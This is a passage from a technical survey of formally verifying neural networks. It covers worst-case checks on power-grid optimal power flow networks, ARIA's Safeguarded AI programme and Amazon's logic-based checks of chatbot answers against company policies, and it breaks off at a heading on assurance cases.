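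The same episode is also the best argument for explicit concepts. The researchers found the fault by looking at the dots and lines the model reported, whose meaning people can check against the image. The purely neural model had no comparable concepts to plot. Such networks also take shortcuts, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* lists known cases in which they relied on watermarks, backgrounds or text in the corner of an X-ray. Accuracy on familiar data does not reveal these shortcuts either.

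But someone has to examine the reported facts, and according to Richards and colleagues, the paper that introduced Scallop had used the same task without doing so. A familiar name can even make people less inclined to check, because the meaning of a variable called *pedestrian* seems settled.

Checking for a shortcut takes much less effort than preventing one. A shortcut like the ones in the car affects whole classes of images, so a small labelled test set can expose it if the set includes pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians. If a network reports the pedestrian correctly in all of 300 such images, its miss rate on similar images is below 1% with 95% confidence. That result is far too weak to justify putting an ambulance on the road, but a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would fail on the first few images.

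## Power-flow limits and neural networks for electricity grids

In a neural network for an electricity grid, a symbol such as "power on line 7" is less likely to lose its meaning in training than *pedestrian* is in a driving network, which has to learn from examples what a pedestrian looks like. Meters measure most of the quantities that matter on a grid, and engineers wrote its rules as equations long before anyone trained a neural network on them.

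### Optimal power flow

Grid operators regularly solve a problem called optimal power flow. They choose the output of each generator so that supply meets demand at the least cost and no generator or line exceeds its limit. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, use a simplified version with only linear equations. It minimises the total cost c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … under three conditions:

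- At every bus, generation − demand = power leaving on the lines.
- On every line, flow = b × (θ₁ − θ₂), and −F ≤ flow ≤ F.
- For every generator, p_min ≤ p ≤ p_max.

A bus is a junction where lines, generators or consumers connect. A generator produces output p at a cost of c per megawatt-hour. The difference between the voltage angles θ₁ and θ₂ measures how far the alternating voltage at one end of a line runs ahead of the voltage at the other. The susceptance b measures how readily the line carries power, and F is the limit on the power it can carry. Engineers call this the DC form because the equations resemble those for direct current, although the grid carries alternating current. It assumes that the size of the voltage is constant.

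Suppose a city at bus B needs 150 MW. A generator at bus A produces power for €20 per megawatt-hour, and a generator in the city produces it for €50. Two lines connect A and B, each with a limit of 80 MW, and the first has twice the susceptance of the second. Both lines have the same angle difference, so the first carries twice as much power as the second. When A sends 120 MW, the first line carries 80 MW and reaches its limit, while the second carries 40 MW. The city has to produce the other 30 MW itself, even though the two lines' limits add up to 160 MW. The total cost is €3,900 an hour.

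A computer solves one such problem quickly, but because wind and solar power make supply uncertain, operators want to solve it for many scenarios in close to real time. A neural network trained on solved examples can predict the generator outputs directly from the demand at each bus. Venzke and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network did this about 100 times faster than a conventional solver. But such a network only approximates solutions that respect the limits, so its outputs may overload a line when demand differs from the training examples.

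### The largest violation over the whole demand range

In 2019 Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis had studied networks that classify the state of a grid as secure or insecure. The 2020 paper studied networks that set the generators, and it covered every demand in a stated range instead of the regions around individual examples. Venzke and colleagues write the trained network as a mixed-integer program in which a 0-1 variable represents each neuron's two cases, as in Katz and colleagues' trial of Gurobi. They add the grid equations and the permitted demand to the same program, and the solver maximises the violation. It returns the size of the violation in megawatts and the demand that causes it, which is more useful to an operator than a report that a property fails.

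A network might set a generator's output to 0.8 × demand − 10 MW, where the generator's limit is 100 MW. The highest demand in the test data is 130 MW, which gives an output of 94 MW, so the network passes every test. But the permitted range of demand goes up to 150 MW, where the output is 110 MW, 10 MW over the limit. The solver finds this violation by maximising 0.8 × demand − 110, the amount by which the output exceeds the limit, over the whole range.

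An engineer could have tested the top of the range if there were only one load, but with many loads, random tests rarely bring total demand near its maximum. Venzke and colleagues let each of the 99 loads in their 118-bus grid vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum. If the loads were equal in size and varied independently, total demand would exceed 85% of the maximum about once in 100,000 samples. The solver, however, can set all 99 loads to 100% at the same time.

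They trained five networks for each of seven standard test grids. Each network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons. The table gives averages over the five networks. "Seen" is the largest violation in 100,000 solved examples, including those used for training.

| Buses | Generator limits: seen (MW) | Generator limits: worst case (MW) | Line limits: seen (MW) | Line limits: worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
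| 9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the largest violation of a generator limit averaged 8 MW across the test examples. The worst case was 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. On the 57-bus grid, the solver established that no permitted demand leads to an overloaded line.

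On a laptop, the search took an average of 3.4 minutes to narrow the range of each neuron and 1.4 minutes to find the worst cases. Comparing the network's answer with the true optimum over the whole range was harder, because the program then has to include the conditions for optimality. This comparison took about 26 minutes for the 118-bus grid and did not finish within three hours for the two largest grids.

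Venzke and colleagues used a shortcut that weakens the guarantee. They fixed every neuron that was always active or always inactive in the 100,000 examples, which was 56% of the neurons on average. The search then skips any demand at which a fixed neuron would switch, so it could miss a larger violation. Engineers can rule this out by proving from the neurons' ranges that the fixed ones never switch.

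In about half of the networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the "slack" generator. The network does not set this generator's output, which covers whatever demand the other generators leave unmet. Supply therefore always equals demand, but the network's errors add up at the slack generator.

The worst demands lay at the edges of the permitted range, which suggested training a network on a wide range and using it only on a narrower one. For three of the grids, narrowing the range from 60–100% to 68–92% cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. The network in the small example would need no retraining if its operators used it only for demands up to 137.5 MW, where its output reaches 100 MW.

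### Alternating current and larger grids

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, reduced worst-case violations by using the physical equations in training, but they still used the DC form. Real grids also have to keep voltages within limits and handle reactive power, which moves back and forth without delivering energy but still loads the lines. The full equations make the problem nonlinear because power is a product of voltage and current.

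Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verify neural networks against these equations on grids of 57 to 793 buses. They compare two designs. A "power network" chooses the generator settings, and an ordinary program then calculates the voltages and flows. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra then gives everything else. The voltage network is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver, and the power network is 40 to 140 times faster. On the test data, both come within about 4% of the optimal cost.

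To reduce the worst-case violations, Giraud and colleagues add upper bounds on them to the training loss. The fast first stage of α,β-CROWN, the tool that encloses a network between straight lines, computes a bound on each violation over the whole demand range. Training lowers the average of these bounds along with the ordinary error.

The order of training matters because the bounds on a product depend on the ranges of its factors. Suppose a voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a current between 0 and 2. When both equal 1, the straight-line bounds on their product are 0.9 and 1.1. Narrowing the voltage range to between 0.95 and 1.05 tightens these bounds to 0.95 and 1.05. Training therefore narrows the ranges of voltages and currents first and adds the penalties for generators later.

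The table shows results for the voltage network. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first, then the result for training with the worst-case penalty. A voltage of 1 is the nominal voltage, and one unit of power is usually 100 MW in these test grids.

| Buses | Generator power: largest violation in tests | Generator power: proved bound | Voltage: largest violation in tests | Voltage: proved bound |
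|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 68.89 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 3.44 / 0.13 |
| 118 | 1.21 / 1.48 | 70.98 / 2.32 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 1.32 / 0.38 |
| 300 | 3.80 / 3.70 | 171.85 / 17.20 | 0.13 / 0.08 | 2.73 / 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 3,820 / 4.66 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 53.0 / 0.35 |

Unlike the worst cases of 2020, which came from completed searches, these bounds came from searches stopped after 100 or 300 seconds, so the true worst case lies somewhere between the test result and the bound. A bound of 3,820 units would be 382,000 MW on a grid with a normal load of about 13,000 MW, so it mostly reflects how loose the calculation was. The new training made the networks far easier to verify, but it is less clear whether it made them behave better. In the tests on the 793-bus grid, the largest generator power violation hardly changed and the largest voltage violation rose from 0.01 to 0.05. On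 the 57-bus grid, the largest generator power violation tripled.

Giraud and colleagues report that they could verify "all operational constraints" of large networks for the first time. This means they obtained a bound for every constraint, not that the networks satisfy them all. One bound allows a voltage 35% outside its limits, far more than any operator would accept, and they acknowledge that this bound may have to come down before wide use.

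The clearest success is again on the 57-bus grid, where the bound on line overloads fell to zero. But the bound applies to flows calculated from the predicted voltages, which do not quite match the real demand. At individual loads on that grid, the mismatch averages 1.6% for active power and 3.5% for reactive power. The flows would shift once customers drew the power they needed, and the proof does not account for that shift. On the 793-bus grid, the mismatch is 15% for active power and 28% for reactive power, and the worst-case training made it larger.

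A small voltage error can produce a large current error. In an example from Giraud and colleagues, a voltage error of 0.01 on a line with a susceptance of 5,000 units becomes a current error of about 50. The power network avoids this mismatch because an exact calculation follows it. The verifier cannot handle that calculation, which works by repeated approximation, so nobody has a proof about the power network's lines. In tests on the 300-bus grid, the power network overloaded a line by up to 1.77 units.

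### Moving an output back within the limits

Engineers can correct a network's output to respect the limits, as the compliance layers did for road-scene labels, instead of proving that the network respects them. *Refining Graphical Neural Network Predictions Using Flow Matching for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses a simple method. It brings each generator's output within its limits, shares out the missing or surplus power in proportion to each generator's range, and repeats this up to 15 times.

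Suppose generator A can produce up to 100 MW and generator B up to 200 MW, demand is 150 MW, and a neural network proposes 110 MW for A and 30 MW for B. The method cuts A to 100 MW, which leaves 20 MW missing. Each round assigns a third of the missing power to A, which is already at its limit, and two thirds to B. After eight rounds, less than 0.005 MW is missing, and the method stops.

The algorithm can also run out of rounds before supply meets demand. Suppose A can produce 900 MW and B 100 MW, demand is 950 MW, and the network proposes 900 and 0. Each round assigns 90% of the missing power to A, which is already at full output, so about 10 MW is still missing after 15 rounds. The algorithm also has no step for line limits, so it could send 150 MW from A to the city in the two-line grid and overload the first line.

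Projecting the network's output onto the feasible set takes all the limits into account. This set contains every combination of outputs that satisfies the equations and limits, and an orthogonal projection moves the network's output to the nearest point in it. The projection is manageable in the DC form, where the set is convex with flat sides. With the full equations, the set can be nonconvex, and the nearest point is hard to find.

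*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) starts from a setting known to be safe and moves as far as possible along the straight line towards the network's output, which avoids searching for the nearest feasible point. If the safe setting is 60 MW, the limit 100 MW and the network's output 110 MW, the method first tries the midpoint, 85 MW. That is allowed, so it tries 97.5 MW, then 103.75 MW, which is too high, and continues halving the interval to approach 100 MW. It keeps only points that it has checked, so the result is feasible even if the feasible set is not convex. Finding a safe starting point for every situation is difficult, so the paper constructs a simpler region entirely inside the feasible set and calculates a point in it with a linear formula.

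In *DC3*, by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, a neural network predicts some of the quantities, a solver computes the rest from the power-flow equations, and a series of small corrections then reduces any violation of the limits (*Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer*, 2026). Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, calls networks with such repair or completion layers "trustworthy by design" and reports uses in real-time risk assessment for grids.

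Operators can also check a neural network's answer for the current demand with just an ordinary power-flow calculation, which gives the load on every line. If a line is over its limit, the software can discard the answer and call a conventional solver. Giraud and colleagues' neural network already includes this calculation and is still at least 40 times faster than full optimisation. Such a runtime monitor can replace the worst-case proof wherever there is time to run the solver. The proof is more useful when there isn't time, or when a neural network screens thousands of scenarios and nobody checks each answer.

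### Wrong data, faults and unusual demand

The proofs, the repair layers and the monitor all use the same equations, with numbers taken from records of the grid. In the two-line example, suppose the records give the first line twice the susceptance of the second, but it really has three times as much. When A sends 120 MW, the lines carry 90 and 30 MW instead of 80 and 40. The first line is overloaded by 10 MW, while every calculation shows it exactly at its limit.

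A fault changes the equations. If the first line fails, all 120 MW flow through the second, which can carry only 80 MW. Operators commonly guard against this by requiring that the grid survive the loss of any single component, which here would limit A to 80 MW. Engineers could add the flows after each possible failure to the mixed-integer program, but this would make the search much larger. Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed layout, so their results no longer apply when an operator switches a line off for maintenance. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) studies neural networks for grids whose lines are switched.

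Demand can also leave the range. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% of the maximum load because the DC problem often has no solution beyond it, and operators would have to cut off some customers. Operators most need reliable advice in this situation, but the proof does not cover it. The boundary is easy to monitor because meters show whether each load is between 60% and 100%. DARPA's drones had no such simple test for whether the camera could see every pedestrian.

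Each proof also covers only one set of outputs at one moment, so it doesn't account for limits on how fast a power station can change its output. A large station cannot jump from 50 to 100 MW in a second, for example. Giraud and colleagues leave these limits to future work.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to extend this kind of proof to AI that runs physical infrastructure. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who that year also led the paper *Towards guaranteed safe AI* on the wider proposal. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems and give guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

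The approach combines a mathematical model of how the surroundings behave (the world model), a specification of what must not happen, and a certificate. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that the controller, combined with the world model, meets the specification. In Venzke and colleagues' work, the line equations are the world model and the limits are the specification.

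In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann wants to extend this to uncertain surroundings. A specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. She doubts that a conventional proof will always be feasible for a neural grid controller, and suggests certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, if a controller halves any deviation of the grid's frequency every second, the square of the deviation falls to a quarter of its value each second. This one line of algebra proves that the frequency returns to normal from any starting point. For a real grid, an AI system would have to search for a quantity that shrinks in this way, and a small, trusted program would check it.

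Some of the planned guarantees were weaker. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) had already widened the aims beyond sound bounds to include estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees". Such an estimate approaches the correct value as computation increases, but the guarantee does not limit the error when the computer stops.

Energy was among the first intended uses. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced SAGEflex, a project to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries with machine-learning software. Its leader, Thomas Morstyn, considers the lack of rigorous safeguards the main obstacle to industry adoption. The project aims to produce safety specifications, a set of test problems and a software platform.

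The programme has since moved away from such uses. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so a dedicated machine-learning team no longer seemed worth its cost. ARIA cancelled that £18 million part of the programme and put more into tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second funding round for physical applications, though existing projects could finish. In September 2026, ARIA opened a call for security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will attack the software. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and other infrastructure. The firewall would protect an operator's commands from intruders, but it would not show that the commands keep the lines within their limits.

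Ammann still lists energy dispatch as a possible application, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Its published results from physical applications are so far preparatory. In the project ARIA features most prominently, a start-up working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models. ARIA has not reported a certified neural controller for a grid.

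### Whether proofs can keep up

A serious objection to the programme is that formal verification works only for fairly small systems. *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*, an August 2024 article in the German magazine t3n, raised this objection and called the gatekeepers purely hypothetical. Yoshua Bengio, then the programme's scientific director, answered that advanced systems are so complex that we must use AI to guard against AI.

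Ammann concedes that the effort needed for proofs has scaled poorly with system size, but expects AI agents to take over the search for proofs, so that people need to trust only the checker. She points to an earlier DARPA programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported in January 2026, however, that Dalrymple thought the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and that controlling the damage was the next best thing.

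The grid results partly support the reply. The bounds for the 793-bus grid became hundreds of times tighter when engineers trained the network with verification in mind, so the difficulty of a proof depends on more than size. Faster search would also help with the queries that ran out of time, but it would not correct a wrong susceptance in the world model. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that help people examine them, along with monitors that compare the model with sensor readings. In the two-line grid, such a monitor could find the error before it did harm. With A sending only 60 MW, the model predicts 40 and 20 MW on the two lines, while the meters would show 45 and 15.

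## Company rules translated into logic to check language models

Most companies have written their rules only in ordinary English, so they have no formula for checking a chatbot's answers about refunds or parental leave. Amazon sells a service meant to provide one, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications built on language models. Language models translate both the company's rules and the chatbot's answers into logic, and a solver then works out whether each answer follows from the rules.

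### From a staff handbook to a verdict

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, uses parental leave as an example. The company uploads a document such as a staff handbook. A language model extracts variables from it, gives each one a description in English, and writes the rules in terms of these variables. Here *full_time* and *eligible* are true or false, and *months* is a whole number for the length of service. In the notation of the stop rule, the leave rule is

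(full_time ∧ months > 12) ⇒ eligible

The service links each rule to the handbook sentences that support it, and a person reviews the rules before the company uses them.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and claims. Suppose an employee writes "I work full-time. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot replies "Yes". The premise is that *full_time* is true, and the claim is that *eligible* is true. Nobody has mentioned length of service. The solver first looks for a situation that fits the rule and the premise but makes the claim false, and finds an employee with six months of service and no right to leave. It then looks for a situation that makes the claim true and finds an employee with 18 months of service. The claim is therefore possible but does not follow from the rule and the premise, and the service returns both situations.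 The chatbot can use them to correct its answer to "Yes, if you have worked here for more than 12 months".

| Result | What the solver finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim is true in every situation that fits | Full-time, 18 months: "You are eligible." |
| Invalid | The claim is false in every situation that fits | Full-time, 18 months: "You are not eligible." |
| Satisfiable | The claim is true in some and false in others | Full-time: "You are eligible." |
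| Impossible | No situation fits the premises and the rules | "I work full-time and I don't work full-time." |

As with the stop rule, the direction of the arrow matters. The leave rule makes people who meet the conditions eligible, but it doesn't make anyone ineligible. If the chatbot tells an employee with three months of service that she is eligible, the solver finds no contradiction and returns "satisfiable". To get "invalid", the company needs a second rule with the arrow reversed, so that anyone eligible must meet both conditions. Most readers of a handbook would assume this second rule, so its writers may never have stated it.

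A "valid" result also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a student who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service might return "valid". It would probably list the fake note as untranslated text, but the company's own software has to act on that. The service reports its findings but never blocks an answer, so it provides only the checking half of a runtime monitor.

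### What 99% soundness means

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service works and how well it did in tests. Nearly all of the researchers work at Amazon. They started from ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. To get wrong answers, they removed conditions, reversed claims or merged contradictory ones. They ended up with 349 valid examples and 173 others. Their reported counts total 1,566 decisions, or three per example. Nobody reviewed the translated policies for this test.

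Three language models separately translate each exchange into logic, and a solver compares the meanings of the translations. For whole numbers, "months > 12" and "months ≥ 13" are the same condition, which a comparison of the text would miss. The confidence in a claim is the share of translations that support it. If two models translate an answer as "eligible" and the third as "not eligible", the confidences are 2/3 for "eligible" and 1/3 for "not eligible". By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three translations agree.

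Bayless and colleagues define soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals) / (all decisions)

The service wrongly approved 13 of the 1,566, which gives a soundness of 99.2%. This is not the chance that an approved answer is correct, because a checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%.

| Method | Soundness | Share of correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were right |
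|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 99.2% | 15.6% | 92.6% |
| Amazon's service, two of three agree | 98.7% | 20.3% | 91.0% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.6% | 31.7% | 93.8% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 98.3% | 29.0% | 92.1% |
| One language model as judge | 94.8% | 53.5% | 87.4% |

At the strictest setting, the service confirmed about one in six correct answers, and about one in 14 of its approvals was wrong. Requiring three translations to agree halved the number of approvals but did not make them more reliable. The three judges, which read the document and the answer without using formal logic, had about the same share of wrong approvals. They approved 26 wrong answers, twice as many as the service, but also almost twice as many correct ones.

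A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, repeats the test with newer models and 563 examples. Soundness rises slightly to 99.4%, the share of correct answers approved falls to 14.9%, and 94.4% of approvals are right. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, but argue that companies with thousands of conversations a day want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. A customer who has read an approved answer would care more about the share of approvals that are right.

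That column also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. About a third of the answers in the test were wrong. If a tenth were wrong and the service behaved as in the later test, it would approve about 134 of 900 correct answers and 2 of 100 wrong ones, so almost 99% of its approvals would be right. But An and colleagues note that their mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make, so neither figure may hold for real chatbot errors.

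Amazon's advertising is less precise than the paper. In December 2024, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. In June 2026, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) claimed "up to 99% accuracy". In the paper, 99% is the soundness. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.7%, because every correct answer that the system didn't confirm counts as an error. The extended dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same examples.

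If the service does not confirm an answer, a language model can rewrite it using the solver's findings. In the later version of the paper, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on policies from six businesses. However, the service itself judged these answers, and repeated attempts give a wrong answer several chances to be approved. A small check with human labels is more reassuring. Its dataset includes 14 questions that the documents do not answer. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, the service had approved an answer to one of them, while the four other methods had each approved answers to between 9 and 14.

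### Where the translations go wrong

The solver's reasoning is exact, but it depends on translations of both the policy and the answer into logic. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) calls translation "an independent point of failure". AWS also warns in its manual that this step may contain errors, and it promises a correct result only if the translation is correct.

Even the manual's leave example is flawed, because it recommends defining the length of service as the number of *complete* months. An employee who has worked for 12 months and two weeks has worked for more than 12 months but has only 12 complete months, so the solver cannot confirm that she is eligible for leave. If the company has also added the reversed rule, the solver will prove that she is not eligible. Changing ">" to "≥" would make her eligible, but also an employee with exactly 12 months, so no condition on whole months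 expresses the rule correctly.

Bayless and colleagues' main example, an invented park, shows the solver's strength and its dependence on the translation. Low-season admission is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, which brings their price to $35.75 after 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in, and the chatbot answers "No". Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged this answer correct.

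The solver found another way to pay. Visitors may cover up to half the admission fee with credits, which are sold in blocks of five at 60 cents per dollar. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off, and with that discount her fee is $38.13. She buys $15 in credits for $9 and pays the other $23.13 in cash, a total of $32.13. Tax brings this to $35.34, six cents less than she has.

However, this depends on what the policy means by "final expense", the amount it taxes. The translation applies the tax to the $32.13 she spends. If the policy means the $38.13 fee, the tax is $3.81 and her total is $35.94, so the chatbot was right. The solver would prove either result, depending on which formula it received, so only the park can confirm which tax it charges.

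Bayless and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy into logic. An early passage rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later one lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The translation missed the connection between the two passages and produced rules that contradicted each other for passengers who were denied boarding. The solver returned "impossible" and identified both rules, so the reviewers could find the mistake. The policy also states that passengers may be refunded after a five-hour delay, but it does not make clear whether this includes those who flew anyway.

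### Four checks on a translation

Redundant translation uses several models to catch mistakes that only some of them make. In the later test, it cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. In each of those 10, either all three translations supported the wrong claim or the policy they shared was wrong. A misleading description of a variable misleads all three models at once.

Test questions can expose errors in the policy itself. The solver can generate situations for a person to judge, such as a full-time employee with 12 months of service who is not eligible. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes a more automatic version, in which a language model invents concrete cases and a solver checks the general formula against them. A translation can produce many correct verdicts and still be wrong if the tests miss the cases where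 it fails. For example, if a handbook grants leave after "at least 12 months" and the translation says "months > 12", tests with 6 and 18 months will both pass, and only a test with exactly 12 will fail.

A third check translates the logic back into plain language. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate that plain-language version into logic again and use a solver to compare the two formulas. They applied this to two Texas legal codes, one of them on transport. If the formulas differ, the method tries to find and repair the step that went wrong. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because both formulas can contain the same mistake. For example, if "at least 12 months" is mistranslated as "months > 12", the return translation is "more than 12 months", which becomes "months > 12" again. A person could spot the mistake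 by comparing the return translation with the original.

Only human review can settle what a company meant. Amazon's service uses fixed templates to show reviewers the rules in English, which avoids another translation by a language model. After reviewers spent several hours correcting the rules for the Ryanair policy, the service confirmed 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and approved none of 18 wrong ones, down from 2. Bayless and colleagues report this as 100% soundness, but with only 18 wrong answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 15%. Reviewers had also held only about a third of the test cases out of revision.

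Reviewers need help as well. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studied rules for who may use which resources in a cloud system. On the hardest part of a task in which people reviewed changes to such rules, accuracy rose from 39% to 93% with a tool that calculates which requests a policy allows and summarises them in readable form. Language models could not replace the tool, because they explained the policies fluently but misjudged what they permitted. Longer documents also give reviewers more to check. In one test, Amazon's translator turned 274 pages into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables.

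### How well language models write specifications

Studies of translation into logic use different texts and often score only the final answer, so there is no single accuracy figure. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2025) used translation and a solver to detect fallacies in arguments, and reached F1 scores of 78% and 80% on two datasets. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) had more encouraging results with a system that designs digital circuits from a specification, which did about as well from English descriptions as from formulas in temporal logic. But people wrote those descriptions specially for the study, while a staff handbook may have many authors who didn't expect a machine to read it.

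*interwhen* (2026) has a language model turn each policy rule into a formal specification and then into a checking program, with a machine-checked proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out programming errors in the checker, but it does not cover the translation from English to the specification, which can mistranslate "at least" as "more than".

Engineers at Collins Aerospace, one of the companies DARPA chose to work on assurance in ANSR, have tried to make that first step more reliable for safety-critical software. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes their work, which was done under a different DARPA programme. OpenAI's coding agent Codex takes requirements in English and writes contracts, which state formally what each software component may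 assume and must guarantee. A verifier then checks the program against the contracts and returns any errors for the agent to repair.

Experts save the lessons from successful attempts as "meta-rules", which later runs can reuse. One meta-rule turns a requirement of the form "if A, then B shall be C" into a contract that assumes A and guarantees B = C. The agent uses another to decide when a component needs memory. For example, a thermostat might have to switch the heater on below the desired range, switch it off above it, and leave it unchanged in between. A contract that mentions only the current temperature cannot express the requirement to leave the heater unchanged, so the meta-rule adds a variable for the previous command.

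The benchmark, taken from a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook, concerns an incubator for newborn babies. In *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues report that with meta-rules the agent completed more than 40 contracts' worth of work and verified all the code in 25 minutes, using about 4 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Without meta-rules, it used nearly 19 million tokens in 33 minutes and did not produce a verifiable result. They report a gain in throughput of about 58-fold, but this ratio means little because the baseline hardly finished anything. The demonstration with meta-rules also used a newer version of the model, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

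Tahat and colleagues keep a meta-rule if enough of the contracts it produces pass the verifier within a set budget. A contract can pass even if it misstates the requirement, and it always passes if its assumption never holds. The contract template includes the page number of the original requirement to help reviewers catch such mistakes.

Symbolic rules can also check the work that agents do with engineering software. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report that such rules added 13 percentage points to a measure of how well airflow simulations capture the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's surface. The result is self-reported by the company that built the system.

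### Rules that suit this method

The method works best for rules with definite conditions, such as ages, dates, amounts and lists of categories. AWS recommends it for mortgage approvals, insurance eligibility and employee benefits, where many simple conditions interact and people easily overlook one. Tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions make translation harder. The logic AWS uses also cannot express "for all" or "there is", so it cannot directly state that no two members of a team may be on leave at once. Exponents and irrational numbers can cause the solver to exceed its time limit.

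Open-ended terms are a more basic obstacle. If a handbook allows extra leave for "serious family reasons", the translator can create a variable *serious_reason*, but a language model must decide from an employee's message whether it is true. Three models may agree that a sick parent counts but disagree about a sick dog. The solver's proof depends on their judgement and does not check it. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) proposes keeping such passages as text for a language model to judge and using a solver for the logical structure around them. This makes it clear which parts of a verdict rest on judgement. A company can also write a rule that such requests go to a manager, and the solver can check that the chatbot never promises the leave itself.

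Rules about actions can be easier to check than rules about answers. A chatbot that can pay refunds does so through a tool call, a command in a fixed format that specifies the order and the amount. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks such calls against a reviewed policy, trusted records and the history of earlier actions. The command needs no translation from English, and the purchase date can come from the company's database instead of the customer's message. The guarantee holds only if the policy's translation into logic and the records are correct.

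## Safety arguments built on symbolic evidence

Amazon's service gives correct verdicts if the translation is right, the car in the crosswind example stays on the road if the sensor error stays small, and the grid calculations hold if the line data are accurate. An assurance case has to include an argument that such conditions hold in operation. A proof therefore settles one claim in the case and adds at least two more: that the formula correctly expresses the safety requirement, and that the mathematical model behaves like the real system.

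Surveys of the field tend to emphasize the claim established by the proof. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) lists three benefits of symbolic components for auditors: they allow proofs that a system keeps a rule, leave a readable record of how it reached a decision, and let engineers change a rule without retraining. The survey covers 150 papers and includes only those that proposed or evaluated a neurosymbolic design for at least one of these purposes, so it shows what researchers are attempting but not whether auditors reach better decisions.

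### AMLAS from hazard to deployment

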